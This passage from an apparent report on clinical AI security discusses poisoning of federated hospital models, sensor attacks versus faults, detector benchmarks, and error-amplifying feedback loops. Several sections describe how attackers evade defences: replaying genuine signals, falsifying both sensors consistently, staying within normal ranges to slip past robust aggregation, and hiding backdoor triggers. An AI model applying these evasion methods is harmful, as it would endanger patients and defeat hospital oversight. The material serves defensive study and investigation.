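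Abtahi gives the example of 50 institutions that each contribute 20,000 records, where one institution's records include 250 that are poisoned. The poisoned records make up 0.025% of the combined data but about 1.2% of that institution's data. They are therefore about 50 times more concentrated at their source, where only local staff can look for them, and the attacker may be one of those staff.

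The coordinator receives a list of numbers that mixes the effects of the false records with those of thousands of genuine ones. Privacy protections may prevent anyone from examining one hospital's list separately. After the lists are combined, every hospital gets the same model, so comparing their copies does not show where the errors began. A dishonest participant can also change its list directly without falsifying any records. Even a full inspection of its data would then not reveal the tampering.

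Some methods of combining contributions give less weight to those that differ sharply from the rest. According to Abtahi, a skilled attacker can evade these methods by staying within the normal range. Innocent contributions can also fall outside that range. For instance, a children's hospital may send unusual changes because its patients are younger. Even if investigators trace an error to one hospital, they still must establish whether an employee, an outside intruder or a coding mistake caused it.

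Privacy law also makes these attacks harder to detect, though perhaps less than hospitals fear. Abtahi argues that many hospitals avoid searching for suspicious patterns across identifiable patient records because they worry about breaking American or European privacy rules. Both sets of rules allow some such analysis under certain conditions, and the paper treats them as practical obstacles that hospitals can overcome.

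### Have such attacks harmed patients?

Abtahi's paper contains no confirmed case of an attack on a clinical AI model that harmed a patient. It ends by warning that theoretical weaknesses could become documented disasters, which implies that its authors knew of no such disasters.

Ordinary failures, by contrast, are easy to find. Mitra and colleagues counted more than 1,460 adverse event reports about AI devices from 2015 to 2024. About 92% concerned malfunctions and 7.8% concerned injuries, but they caution that finding the root causes would take in-depth investigation. They also describe two security recalls of insulin pumps or their accessories, which were not necessarily AI devices. One recall affected more than 90,000 users because of a possible weakness in remote controllers. The other covered more than 64,000 pumps because a stranger nearby might have been able to connect wirelessly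 and change the insulin delivery. They do not report an attack in either case.

Hallajiyan and colleagues refer to "numerous real-world attacks" in the literature on connected glucose systems, and give the example of intercepting Bluetooth signals between a glucose meter and a phone. This example is a reason to take the technique seriously, but it describes a method of attack, not an injury to a patient.

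The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no attacks have happened. Biasin and colleagues point out that, in general, an attack may have taken place without anyone discovering it. This applies especially to attacks of this kind, because a successful one could be recorded as a poor image, a high glucose reading or a missed diagnosis. For an investigator with no other information, a fault is still the better first guess, because devices often produce bad images and wrong readings on their own. But that guess relies on reports whose causes are mostly unestablished, so some of the apparent faults may have been attacks.

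## Can the data alone tell an attack from a fault?

An investigator may have little evidence beyond the recorded measurements, such as a heart tracing, a list of glucose readings or a scan. These often show that a measurement was wrong, but are much less reliable for telling whether somebody caused the error on purpose.

### A change in the patient or in the measurement

If a monitor reports a heart rate of 150, the patient's heart may be racing or the reading may be false. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins (2026), in *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, express this difference formally. They write the reading from sensor *c* at time *t* as

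x(c,t) = f_c(S(t), ε(c,t))

Here S(t) is the patient's physical state, f_c is the process by which the sensor turns that state into a reading, and ε is noise. The notation "do" marks an intervention, meaning that something sets a value from outside. A genuine clinical event sets the patient's state, do(S(t) = s̃), while an attack sets the reading, do(x(c,t) = x̃), and leaves the state unchanged.

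When a patient's condition changes, every working sensor should register it, allowing for delay and noise. A reading that changes alone should stop matching the others, so comparing sensors can help to tell a sick patient from a false reading.

The equation does not distinguish an attack from a fault because it has no term for who or what changed the reading. A loose sensor looks the same as an attack in this model, since both change the reading without changing the patient.

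### Intensive-care recordings with known attacks

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins built a benchmark from 627 recordings of intensive-care patients, each about five minutes long. Each recording includes an electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the heart's electrical activity, a photoplethysmogram (PPG), which uses light to measure the pulse, and an alarm for a life-threatening heart rhythm. Experts had judged 231 of the alarms true and 396 false.

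The researchers cut the recordings into ten-second windows, chose 1,173 clean ones and added simulated attacks to each. They kept the originals, so they could run the same alarm program on both versions and see whether an attack had created or silenced an alarm. A real incident does not allow this comparison, because nobody has the signal that would have arrived without the attack.

Some of the attacks replay an earlier stretch of genuine signal, from the same patient or another one. Others add invented values, either within the range that would be plausible for the patient or outside it. The invented values take the form of a brief spike, a frozen reading, a gradual ramp or a constant offset. The benchmark also has three levels of attacker:

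- The least capable attacker controls one signal, such as the PPG from a separate pulse oximeter, while the other signal stays genuine.
- A more capable attacker controls both signals but alters each one separately.
- The most capable attacker alters both signals consistently, for example by replaying the same past moment in both, or by stretching both in time so that the heart seems to beat more slowly.

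The researchers tested six detectors that learn what normal signals look like and flag departures from them. The training data contained no attacks. One measure of the detectors' performance is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attacked window as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

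With thresholds meant to flag 10% of normal windows, the detectors caught 89–98% of sustained attacks that used implausible values, 38–68% of those that used plausible values, and at most 20.2% of replays. The table shows the hardest attacks to detect, with AUROC calculated by comparing each attacked window with its own clean original.

| Signals the attacker controls | Attack | AUROC of the six detectors | Alarms suppressed on a monitor that uses both signals |
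|---|---|---|---|
| PPG only | Replay | 0.49–0.55 | 38% |
| Both, coordinated | Replay | 0.50–0.55 | 48% |
| Both, coordinated | False change in heart rate | 0.49–0.54 | 24% |

The detectors therefore did about as well as chance against coordinated replay, even though the attack silenced nearly half the alarms. Replayed signals are hard to spot because they are real heartbeats recorded earlier. A check that the researchers built specifically to find mismatches between heartbeat and pulse did little better (0.55 against coordinated replay). They regard these failures as a limitation of current general-purpose detectors and do not claim that such attacks are undetectable in principle.

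The last column needs more caution. It describes a reference monitor that the researchers wrote, which raises an alarm only if the ECG and the PPG agree. Requiring agreement is a common way to reduce false alarms, and it did so here. A monitor using the ECG alone repeated 42% of the false alarms for a very slow heart rate, while the two-signal monitor repeated none. But the rule also lets an attacker who controls one signal block an alarm. The 48% comes from only 47 windows in which the monitor would otherwise have sounded. Even without an attack, the monitor caught only 65% of the true alarms for a stopped heart and 20% of those for a very fast heart rate.

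### Attack, fault or sick patient?

The six detectors only say how unusual a signal is. To test whether software could name the cause, Ugwuabonyi and Perkins trained a classifier on labelled examples of attacks, faults and genuine clinical events. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of windows labelled as attacks that really are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that the classifier labels as attacks):

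F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The classifier scored 0.97 for attacks, 0.67 for faults and 0.04 for clinical events. It labelled 40.2% of the fault windows as attacks. Of the 92 windows with a genuine clinical event, it identified two and labelled 71 as attacks and 19 as faults. Hospital staff who relied on this classifier might investigate an attack while a patient's heart was failing.

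The score of 0.97 is also less impressive than it sounds, because about 89% of the windows the classifier sorted were attacks. A program that labeled every window an attack would score about 0.94.

The researchers checked whether the poor results came from the way they had built the test. They had put the attacks before the alarm in each recording, while the clinical events came after it, so the classifier might have learned position instead of cause. When they put the attacks after the alarm too, the F1 for attacks stayed at about 0.97, but the F1 for faults fell to between 0.08 and 0.21. When those attacks were on the PPG alone, the classifier labelled 159 of 184 fault windows as attacks. Cutting the clinical events into more overlapping windows for training raised the F1 for events slightly, to 0.22.

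Ugwuabonyi and Perkins acknowledge that they designed the spikes, ramps and frozen readings to resemble sensor faults, so some of this confusion comes from the benchmark rather than the classifier. Investigators still face this difficulty, because an attacker can imitate a fault. But nobody knows how often real attackers do so, and the 40.2% therefore does not estimate how often a hospital would confuse attacks with faults. The "fault" class also combines windows with confirmed artefacts and false alarms for which the researchers found little sign of a bad signal.

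The researchers list other limitations. The attacks are simulated and fixed in advance, so no attacker adapts to the detector. The alarm program covers only three heart-rate alarms, and both it and the heartbeat-and-pulse check depend on finding individual beats within ten seconds. The recordings are short, centre on alarms and include no network traffic. The same patient may appear in both the training and the test recordings. The researchers did not tune the detectors, most of which worked on a coarser version of the signal. Better detectors might well do better on the same recordings. Some of the larger plausible-value attacks also reached the edge of the plausible range, so their severity levels are only a ranking.

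Simulation is hard to avoid in this field. Hasan, Islam and Hossain (2026), in *DSTAN-Med*, explain that no public dataset of patient monitoring contains confirmed real attacks of this kind, because such attacks are crimes and staging them on working equipment would endanger patients. Their detector is 7.4 to 8.3 percentage points more sensitive than the strongest earlier one, but it reports only whether an attack is present and has no category for a fault. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), a paper on industrial control systems, had already noted that most methods for detecting sensor attacks could not tell an attack from a faulty sensor.

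### Why a second sensor helps only so much

If the ECG shows 40 beats a minute and the PPG shows 80, at least one of them is wrong, but the data may not show which. The PPG clip may have slipped off, so the disagreement is weak evidence of an attack. An attacker could also falsify both signals to show 80, which would remove the warning, so agreement is weak evidence that both readings are right.

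Control engineers have proved a related limit. According to *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014), a system's true state cannot be reconstructed correctly once an attacker controls half or more of the sensors, because several states then fit the same measurements. One bad sensor out of two is therefore enough to prevent reconstruction, but two good sensors out of three can outvote the bad one, provided that each sensor alone carries enough information to work out the state. The proof allows the false values to be anything, so it should also apply to broken sensors.

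*Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, repeats essentially the same limit. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) disputes it and claims that in some systems the true state can be recovered from several successive readings even when half or more of the sensors are under attack. All three papers deal with systems that follow known linear equations. Because a patient's body does not follow such equations, the 2025 claim offers a hospital little help even if it is right.

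In practice, a false signal often looks odd in itself, so software can use that as well as the disagreement between the signals. In the benchmark, a program correctly identified which of the two signals an attacker had altered 86% of the time. For replays, it was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Under stricter conditions, software can separate attacks from faults. In *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025) consider a controller that receives readings from a machine and sends commands back. One detector sits with the controller and checks whether the readings fit the commands the controller sent. A second sits with the machine and checks whether the commands that arrive fit the readings the machine sent. A skilled attacker can fool the first detector, but fooling both at once is difficult.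 Xue and colleagues prove that faults and attacks affect the two detectors differently, and support the proof with simulations.

An insulin pump with a glucose sensor has a similar loop, with the patient in place of the machine. The proof needs known equations that stay the same over time, but a patient's response to insulin changes with food, sleep and illness. The proof also assumes that attacks happen on the connection and faults happen in the equipment. A bug that corrupted readings in transit, like the one that made a diabetes app log some glucose values twice, would presumably look like an attack.

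### How much a flag should change an investigator's mind

Even a detector that catches nearly every attack can be wrong most of the times it raises a flag. Suppose every incident is either an attack or a fault, and a detector flags 95% of attacks and 40% of faults. Both rates are assumptions, although the benchmark's classifier flagged close to 40% of faults.

If one incident in 1,000 is an attack, then 100,000 incidents include 100 attacks and 99,900 faults. The detector flags 95 of the attacks and 39,960 of the faults, so about 0.24% of flagged incidents are attacks. If one incident in ten is an attack, then 1,000 incidents include 100 attacks and 900 faults. The detector flags 95 of the attacks and 360 of the faults, so about 21% of flagged incidents are attacks.

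The same detector gives equally strong evidence in both cases. Its likelihood ratio, the rate at which it flags attacks divided by the rate at which it flags faults, is 95 ÷ 40, or about 2.4. A flag therefore multiplies the prior odds of an attack by about 2.4. In the first case, the odds rise from 1 to 999 to about 2.4 to 999, so an attack is still very unlikely.

| Share of incidents that are attacks | Chance of an attack after a flag | Chance of an attack with no flag | Likelihood ratio needed for a 50% chance | Likelihood ratio needed for a 95% chance |
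|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.24% | 0.008% | 999 | about 19,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3% | 0.08% | 99 | about 1,900 |
| 1 in 10 | 21% | 0.9% | 9 | 171 |

At these rates, the absence of a flag is stronger evidence than a flag, since it divides the odds of an attack by 12. But the benchmark suggests that the detector would mostly miss well-coordinated attacks, so the absence of a flag is only weak evidence against a capable attacker.

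Catching more attacks would barely help, because a detector that flagged every attack but also 40% of faults would have a likelihood ratio of only 2.5. To reach a ratio of 999 while catching 95% of attacks, it would have to flag fewer than one fault in 1,000. Developers should therefore test detectors on large numbers of real faults. Studies that report only attacks and normal signals omit the share of faults flagged, which is the figure an investigator most needs.

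Investigators can also combine evidence by multiplying likelihood ratios, but only if the pieces are independent once the cause is given. Three independent detectors with a ratio of 2.4 each would have a combined ratio of about 13. Three detectors that all read the same ECG are not independent, because one detached lead can set off all of them. Stronger evidence has to come from another source and be rare in faults. It might be a value that changed between the device and the hospital's server, or a reading whose cryptographic signature fails. If one kind of mismatch occurred in half of attacks and one in 1,000 faults, its ratio would be 500. Together with a flag from one independent detector, it would raise the chance of an attack from one in 1,000 to about 54%.

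Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, apply this kind of comparison to systems that manage small electricity sources such as solar panels. They argue that physical measurements alone do not separate faults from attacks accurately, so they compare the value measured in the field with the values in the network packet and the software's log. In one of their five worked cases, the field value was 1,156,739.528 but the packet and the log both showed 1,430,307.59, which suggests that the value was changed in transit. When all three showed the same abnormal value and the software had processed it as expected, they concluded that the equipment was faulty. That conclusion is less certain, because somebody may have tampered with the sensor.

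In the fifth case, the equipment really had failed, but an attacker had also altered the packet slightly, and the method attributed the failure to the attack. So a mismatch can be good evidence of a breach but not that the breach caused the harm. Five cases are also too few to estimate the rate of either type of error, so nobody can yet calculate a likelihood ratio for the method.

### What an attack reveals about the attacker

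Even when investigators are confident that somebody altered the data, they may be unable to tell from the alteration what the attacker wanted. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) proves this for linear models, which calculate an output as a weighted sum of the inputs. It describes an attacker by what the attacker believes about the model, which changes they can make, and what they are trying to achieve. For any observed attack and any choice of two of these characteristics, some value of the third makes that attack the best one available, so the attack fits a whole class of attackers.

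The part of the proof about capabilities is fairly intuitive. With the attacker's beliefs and aims held fixed, suppose the attacker has a limited budget for changing the data, and each change uses exactly as much of it as the attacker would gain from that change. If the budget is just large enough for the observed attack, no other attack within it can gain more, so the observed attack is optimal.

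The theorem assumes that the attacker makes the best attack available and alters the inputs to a model already in use, not its training data. It also assumes that the defender knows the general form of the attacker's reasoning and can see exactly what changed, which requires the clean input. The proof of the part about aims also requires an invertible model matrix. A hospital would often know less than this defender, and missing information can only make identification harder. The theorem does not cover more complex models.

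In experiments, Choi and colleagues searched for an attacker that would explain the observed attacks. With linear models, they could reproduce the attacks almost perfectly while learning little about the attacker. They scored their estimates on a scale where 1 is as good as knowing the truth and 0 is no better than the starting guess. Their estimate of the attacker's capabilities scored 1.00 with two input variables but 0.07 with 16, even though they had supplied part of the answer. With somewhat more complex models and many attacks, they recovered the attacker's aims and capabilities almost completely on synthetic data. However, with 12 input variables, the score for the attacker's beliefs stayed near 0.5 whether they used 100 attacks or 5,000.

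Choi and colleagues' theorem holds for any change to the input, including one caused by a loose sensor. An investigator who assumed an attack would therefore find a hypothetical attacker whose motives explained the data, even if the cause was a loose sensor. Finding such an explanation is not evidence that there was an attacker. However, Choi and colleagues do not consider innocent faults, so they have not proved that attacks and faults are indistinguishable.

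A defender may not need to identify the attacker to improve the system. In most of the tests that had measurable room for improvement, defences based on the inferred attacker gave roughly 90–100% of the benefit of knowing the real one. A hospital might use the same approach to protect future patients, but it would not help explain what had happened to a patient who was already harmed.

### Detectors of altered scans

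The results for medical images look much better. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) report detecting up to 99.8% of adversarial images. Their method adds a little random noise to an image and runs the model on it again. The attacker's changes are delicate, so noise tends to disrupt them and the model returns to the answer it would have given without the attack. An untouched image should get nearly the same answer both times. The detector flags an image if the answer changes by more than a set amount.

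They tested this method on chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, with three models and four standard types of attack. On average, it flagged 94.8% of attacked images and 3.0% of clean ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 32, far better than 2.4.

The comparison favours the detector because the main test used only images that the model had originally classified correctly and left out attacks that failed to change the model's answer. For one model on chest X-rays, detection fell to 86.1% when the researchers used the complete set of 624 test images and included failed attacks. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable if the concern is harm, since they do not change the diagnosis, but an investigator looking for signs of an intruder would want to find them too. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also say attackers cannot adapt to their method, but they base this on the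 effect of noise on the attacks they tried and report no test against an attacker who knew about the detector.

More importantly for investigators, the ratio of 32 compares attacked images with clean ones. After a misdiagnosis, the alternative to an attack is often a bad image, and the researchers did not test any. They could simulate them, as *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) does to test a different kind of detector. Its simulated defects include blurring from head movement, ghost images from breathing, uneven brightness and stripes from radio-frequency errors. The ratio would still be about 32 if the noise method flagged 3% of such images, but it would drop to 2.4 if the method flagged 40%.

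It is hard to predict whether the detector would mistake a faulty image for an attack. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska note that noise has more effect on images about which the model is already unsure, and these may well include blurred scans. But an artefact might lead the model to a confident wrong answer that noise does not change, in which case the detector would correctly leave the image unflagged.

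*USAD* (2026) tested two versions of a detector on ordinary photographs. Each was set to flag only 1% of batches from a separate, slightly different collection of genuine photographs, yet they caught 99.57% and 99.93% of the batches that contained attacked images. So software can sometimes tolerate an innocent change and still detect an attack. But these detectors worked because the attack changed the images more than the innocent difference did, and a broken scanner could cause a larger change than either. They also judge batches of images, as many drift detectors do, so they could not show whether one patient's scan was altered.

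High scores can also come from a flaw in the test. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins examined a public dataset that combines network traffic with patients' vital signs. A classifier found every attack when the data included identifiers such as the machines' network addresses. Without the identifiers and certain network flags, it found 49% of the attacks. It had largely learned which machine the attacks came from, which would not help against an attacker using a different one.

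## How does harm grow while its cause is unknown?

While investigators look for the cause of an injury, the hospital may go on using the software and retraining it. An error can then spread in four ways. The model's wrong outputs may become labels in its own training data. Treatment that follows a prediction may change the outcome that staff record, and the record then misleads the next version of the model. Clinicians may come to rely on the tool and stop catching its mistakes. The software's maker may send the same bad update to many hospitals. These routes can spread accidental errors and an attacker's changes equally well.

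### Errors that become training labels

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a feedback loop in intensive care. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. The doctor believes the prediction and gives palliative care, which eases symptoms without treating the illness, and the patient dies from lack of treatment. In the record, the prediction now looks correct. When the model is retrained, this death counts as evidence that similar patients die, so the model predicts death more readily.

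One study simulated a loop in which a model's wrong predictions alter the labels it later learns from. It used records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019, in which roughly 10% of patients died. The researchers retrained the model every year. Whenever it wrongly predicted a death, they changed that patient's label from "survived" to "died" before the next retraining. They compared this model with one retrained on the true labels and with a static one trained only on the first two years. The model retrained on true labels did best, and the one retrained on altered labels did worse than the static model.

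The loop raised the false positive rate, which here is the share of surviving patients the model had predicted would die. In one test, the rate started at 20% and rose with each update, while the AUROC stayed about the same. AUROC measures only how the model ranks patients, and the loop left that ranking mostly intact while pushing more patients over the threshold for a predicted death, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

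This was a worst case, as Adam and colleagues acknowledge, because the doctor always followed the model and a wrong prediction was always fatal. Their later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), keeps the same assumption for most of its tests but shows that developers' choices affect the size of the effect. On the intensive-care data, the threshold with the best initial F1 score had a false positive rate of 19%, but a more cautious threshold, with a rate of 9%, gave better results on average after 2002. When the false positive rate started at 20%, a large neural network deteriorated much faster than a simple statistical model, although the network performed better when both were trained on enough data with true labels.

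The loop also makes the original cause harder to find. Once a model influences decisions, Adam and colleagues write, there is "no longer a way to disentangle human from machine error" in the labels. They tested three methods for detecting wrong labels on two non-medical datasets, one about incomes and one about credit risk. On the income data, all three found random errors better than chance but had more trouble with errors the loop had produced. On the credit data, none found the loop's errors better than chance. An investigator who reaches the sepsis records in September may therefore find many wrong labels and be unable to tell which date from June and which the model has added since.

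### Treatment that changes the recorded outcome

A correct prediction can also make the next version of a model less accurate. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to die, and the staff act on the warning and save her, her record shows signs of danger followed by survival. A model retrained on many such records learns to underestimate the danger of those signs.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. For one experiment, they divided the Boston records into ten equal periods. They trained a model to predict death on one period, simulated its use in the next, and relabelled as survivors some patients whose deaths it had correctly predicted, as if the warning had saved them. They also changed 1% of the labels from survival to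 death, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model had rated them safe. They then retrained the model on the changed records and repeated the process.

Even when only 5% of the correct warnings saved a life, one retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. False alarms rose from about 560 to 730 per 1,000 patients who would have survived anyway. Both figures are high because the researchers had set the model to catch 90% of deaths. The loss levelled off after two or three retrainings. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), which summarises the version later published in a journal, gives the loss of specificity after one retraining as 9% to 39%.

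One model can also spoil another's training data. In the New York records that Vaid and colleagues used, 404 of 1,074 deaths followed an acute kidney injury. A model that helps staff prevent kidney injuries will prevent some of those deaths, and a new model for predicting death then learns from records in which patients with dangerous signs survived. When half of the kidney model's correct warnings were effective, 185 of the 404 deaths disappeared from the training data and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

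The researchers tried leaving out the patients whose treatment a prediction had changed, or marking them in the data. Neither fix fully restored performance, and both require the hospital to know which patients these were. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied a model that had been in clinical use rather than a simulated one, and cautiously suggests that removing the affected outcomes may help. The problem extends beyond these two settings. According to *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), any risk score that prompts treatment influences the outcome, so a replacement model fitted to the resulting data will estimate the risks wrongly.

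Sometimes a model harms patients while its measured accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. The hospital uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would have helped.

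An invented example shows why nobody might notice. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast tumours. When it gave them all radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast tumours lived for six months. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of the patients with fast tumours live that long, while the others do as well as before. Twenty more patients die within six months, but the two groups' survival rates are now further apart, so the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. If the hospital retrained the model, the new version would predict even worse survival for patients with fast tumours.

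Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting with two groups of patients, where the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. It also happened in their simulations with ordinary treatment effects, and in some the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. In the same setting, the AUROC of a model that prompts useful treatment for high-risk patients may fall, because the patients it flags no longer come to harm. A rise or fall in AUROC therefore does not show whether an update helped or hurt. To find out, an investigator has to know whom the hospital treated before it adopted the model.

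### Clinicians who come to rely on the tool

Both kinds of loop strengthen as clinicians follow the tool more often. In the sepsis example, a nurse who trusts the alert may order fewer tests on her own initiative. A patient the software misses then goes untested, sepsis never appears in the chart, and the next version learns that similar patients are healthy.

Adam and colleagues varied how much their simulated doctors trusted the model. When the doctors accepted 50% to 90% of its false predictions of death, instead of all of them, the false positive rate rose more slowly. In another test, the doctors trusted the model less as its false positive rate rose. This slowed the loop for one type of model but not for another. The second type's threshold had shifted in a way that made it look better on the original training data, so the doctors kept trusting it.

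The doctors in that second test had an advantage because they were told the model's error rate on clean records. A real hospital may have only records that the model has already affected. In those records, a false prediction of death that led to a death looks correct, so real doctors might trust the model more as it gets worse. However, because the doctors in the test were simulated, the results don't show how much real doctors change their behaviour.

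When staff rely on several models, acting on one model's warning can also invalidate another's predictions. Treatment changes the patient's test results, so a prediction that another model made an hour earlier no longer describes her. Vaid and colleagues simulated this for a kidney model and a mortality model. When staff acted on 10% of correct predictions, 259 predictions became invalid. At 75%, nearly 13,000 did, and the share of the mortality model's predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 0.49 to 0.35. An altered kidney model could therefore cause errors that appear to come from an untouched mortality model.

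### A toy model of the loop

A simple equation shows how quickly copied labels can make a model worse. It is a toy, with invented numbers that do not come from any hospital:

m′ = c + k[(1 − a)e + am]

Here m is the model's current error rate and m′ is its error rate after the next update. A share a of the training labels is copied from the model's own outputs. The rest are independent of those outputs and have an error rate of e. The factor k is how strongly label errors affect the model, and c is the error that would remain even with perfect labels. The equation covers labels that repeat the model's mistakes, but not correct predictions that change the outcome.

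Let c = 0.05, k = 1.2 and e = 0.02. If none of the labels are copied, the error rate is 0.05 + 1.2 × 0.02, or 7.4%, after every update. Now suppose that staff begin to rely on the tool, and 60% of the labels come from it. The error rate rises to 11.3% after one update, 14.1% after two and 16.1% after three. It approaches the level at which m′ equals m:

m = [c + k(1 − a)e] ÷ (1 − ka)

With a = 0.6, that is 0.0596 ÷ 0.28, or about 21%. The error rate has almost tripled without a bug or an intruder.

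Suppose something corrupts the June update and raises the error rate once, by five percentage points. If the software assesses 1,000 patients a month, it makes 50 extra errors in June. The July version learns partly from June's outputs, so a share ka of the extra error carries over. That share is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, which means 36 extra errors in July, 26 in August and so on. The total is 1 ÷ (1 − ka), or about 3.6, times June's extra errors, which comes to 179. Of these, 154 happen in the first six months, the shorter end of Abtahi's estimate of how long poisoning would commonly go undetected.

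| Share of labels copied from the model (a) | Long-run error rate | Total effect of a one-time corruption, as a multiple of its initial size | Part of the extra error left after six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 10.4% | 1.6 | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 21.3% | 3.6 | 14% |
| 0.7 | 35.8% | 6.3 | 35% |

The extra error shrinks with each update only if ka is below 1. With these numbers, that means fewer than five in six labels are copies. If nine in ten are copies, ka is 1.08 and each update makes the extra error 8% larger. A straight-line equation can't describe this growth for long, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The equation already gives impossible long-run values once the copied share passes about 0.79.

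The equation has no term for intent, so if the careless clerk and the dishonest employee each raise the June error rate by five points, the error rates will be the same in every later month. The error rate does depend on whether the cause continues. A laboratory code that stays wrong, or an intruder who returns every month, might add one point to the error at every update instead of five points once. With a = 0.6, the error rate would eventually settle 3.6 points higher. The shape of the curve may therefore help an investigator tell a single event from a continuing one, but not a fault from a breach.

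### What slows the loop inside one hospital

The most direct remedy is to use more labels that do not depend on the model. In the toy model, lowering the copied share from 0.6 to 0.3 cuts the long-run error rate from 21.3% to 10.4%. Keeping the copied share at 0.6 but making the independent labels perfect lowers it only to 17.9%. With these numbers, a hospital would reduce errors more by collecting more independent labels than by perfecting the few it has.

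A doctor who reviews the chart without seeing the software's score might provide an independent label for sepsis. Adam and colleagues propose recording clinicians' opinions just before and just after they see a prediction, for a random sample of patients, because a doctor asked later may already have been influenced by the prediction. Some labels can't be observed, such as whether treatment would have saved a patient who received palliative care because of a prediction.

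Records from before the hospital adopted the model are also independent of it. Retraining more often made no significant difference to the outcome when Adam and colleagues kept the original training data and added to it. Frequent retraining did much more damage when they kept only the most recent 5,000 or so records, because the altered labels soon made up a larger part of the data. But old records go out of date. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (Guan and Bates, 2025) reviews evidence that models trained on older data do worse than those trained on recent data, including a study of British heart surgery from 2012 to 2019.

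Hospitals can also discard suspect records. In both papers by Adam and colleagues, the most effective fix on the intensive-care data was to drop every new patient for whom the model had predicted death. This removes many correct labels along with the wrong ones, and it works only if the hospital knows which kind of error the loop produces. A hospital that chooses rollback has a similar problem, because the earlier version would have to be retrained at some point and the copied labels would still be in the records.

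Human correction helps more than the number of wrong labels it prevents would suggest. In a 2022 test, one model had a false positive rate of 20%, but simulated staff caught half of its errors before they became labels. Another had a rate of 10% and no correction. Both had produced about the same number of wrong labels by the first update, but the corrected model deteriorated considerably less. Adam and colleagues explain that a stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, while the simulated staff caught errors of every kind. Real staff may not catch such a wide range, because they are probably worst at spotting the most convincing errors.

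Delaying the next retraining can increase the total harm. If the hospital in the toy model updates its software every three months instead of every month, the corrupted version and each of its successors stay in use for three months, and the total rises from 179 extra errors to 536. Delay slows the growth if ka is above 1. Otherwise it helps only if the hospital uses the time to find the bad records or to wait for outcomes that do not depend on the model. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, point out that outcomes such as death or a second cancer may arrive long after the prediction. They also argue against never updating, since drift affects locked models too. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) likewise call updates necessary but warn that they may bring new risks.

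### One update, many hospitals

The loops inside one hospital take several updates to build up, but a shared update can do harm in many places on the day it is released. In one of Abtahi's hypothetical attacks, a poisoned model from a large supplier affects an estimated 50 to 200 institutions at once and takes more than a year to find. An accidental error in the same product would reach the same institutions.

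A feedback loop at one hospital can also affect others that share the model. If the maker retrains the model on records from all its customers, labels that the model has spoiled at one hospital help train the next version, which every hospital receives.

Staged release limits the damage by sending an update to a few hospitals first. Suppose 100 hospitals use a sepsis alert that normally misses 20 patients a month at each hospital, and a bad update raises that to 22. Over 45 hospital-months (five hospitals for nine months, or 45 hospitals for one), the maker would expect 900 misses without the update, give or take about 30 by chance. The update adds 90, which is enough to stand out.

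Collecting enough evidence requires those 90 missed patients, however the maker releases the update. But the release plan affects how many more patients are missed while hospitals confirm who had sepsis. Suppose confirmation takes two months. If all 100 hospitals install the update at once, they collect enough evidence in about two weeks, but another 400 patients go undetected before the cases are confirmed. If only five hospitals have the update, another 20 go undetected during the delay.

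| Release | Time to collect the evidence | Extra missed patients in that time | Extra missed patients during the two-month delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 hospitals at once | About two weeks | 90 | 400 | 490 |
| Five hospitals first | Nine months | 90 | 20 | 110 |

Investigators can compare hospitals that have installed the update with those still running the old version. If misses rise only at the updated hospitals, the update is the likely cause. If they rise everywhere, something else has changed, such as the patients or a laboratory code that all the hospitals use. Neither result shows whether somebody tampered with the update.

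Nine months is a long trial for software that its maker retrains every month, but a shorter trial would catch only larger errors. A backdoor could also go unnoticed in the first stage if its trigger did not appear there. A trial that ends before the next retraining cannot reveal a feedback loop. Before adopting a model, hospitals often run silent trials, in which the software makes predictions that clinicians do not see. Adam and colleagues note that these trials cannot capture error amplification through such a loop either, because an unseen prediction changes neither the treatment nor the label.

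## What can continuous monitoring show?

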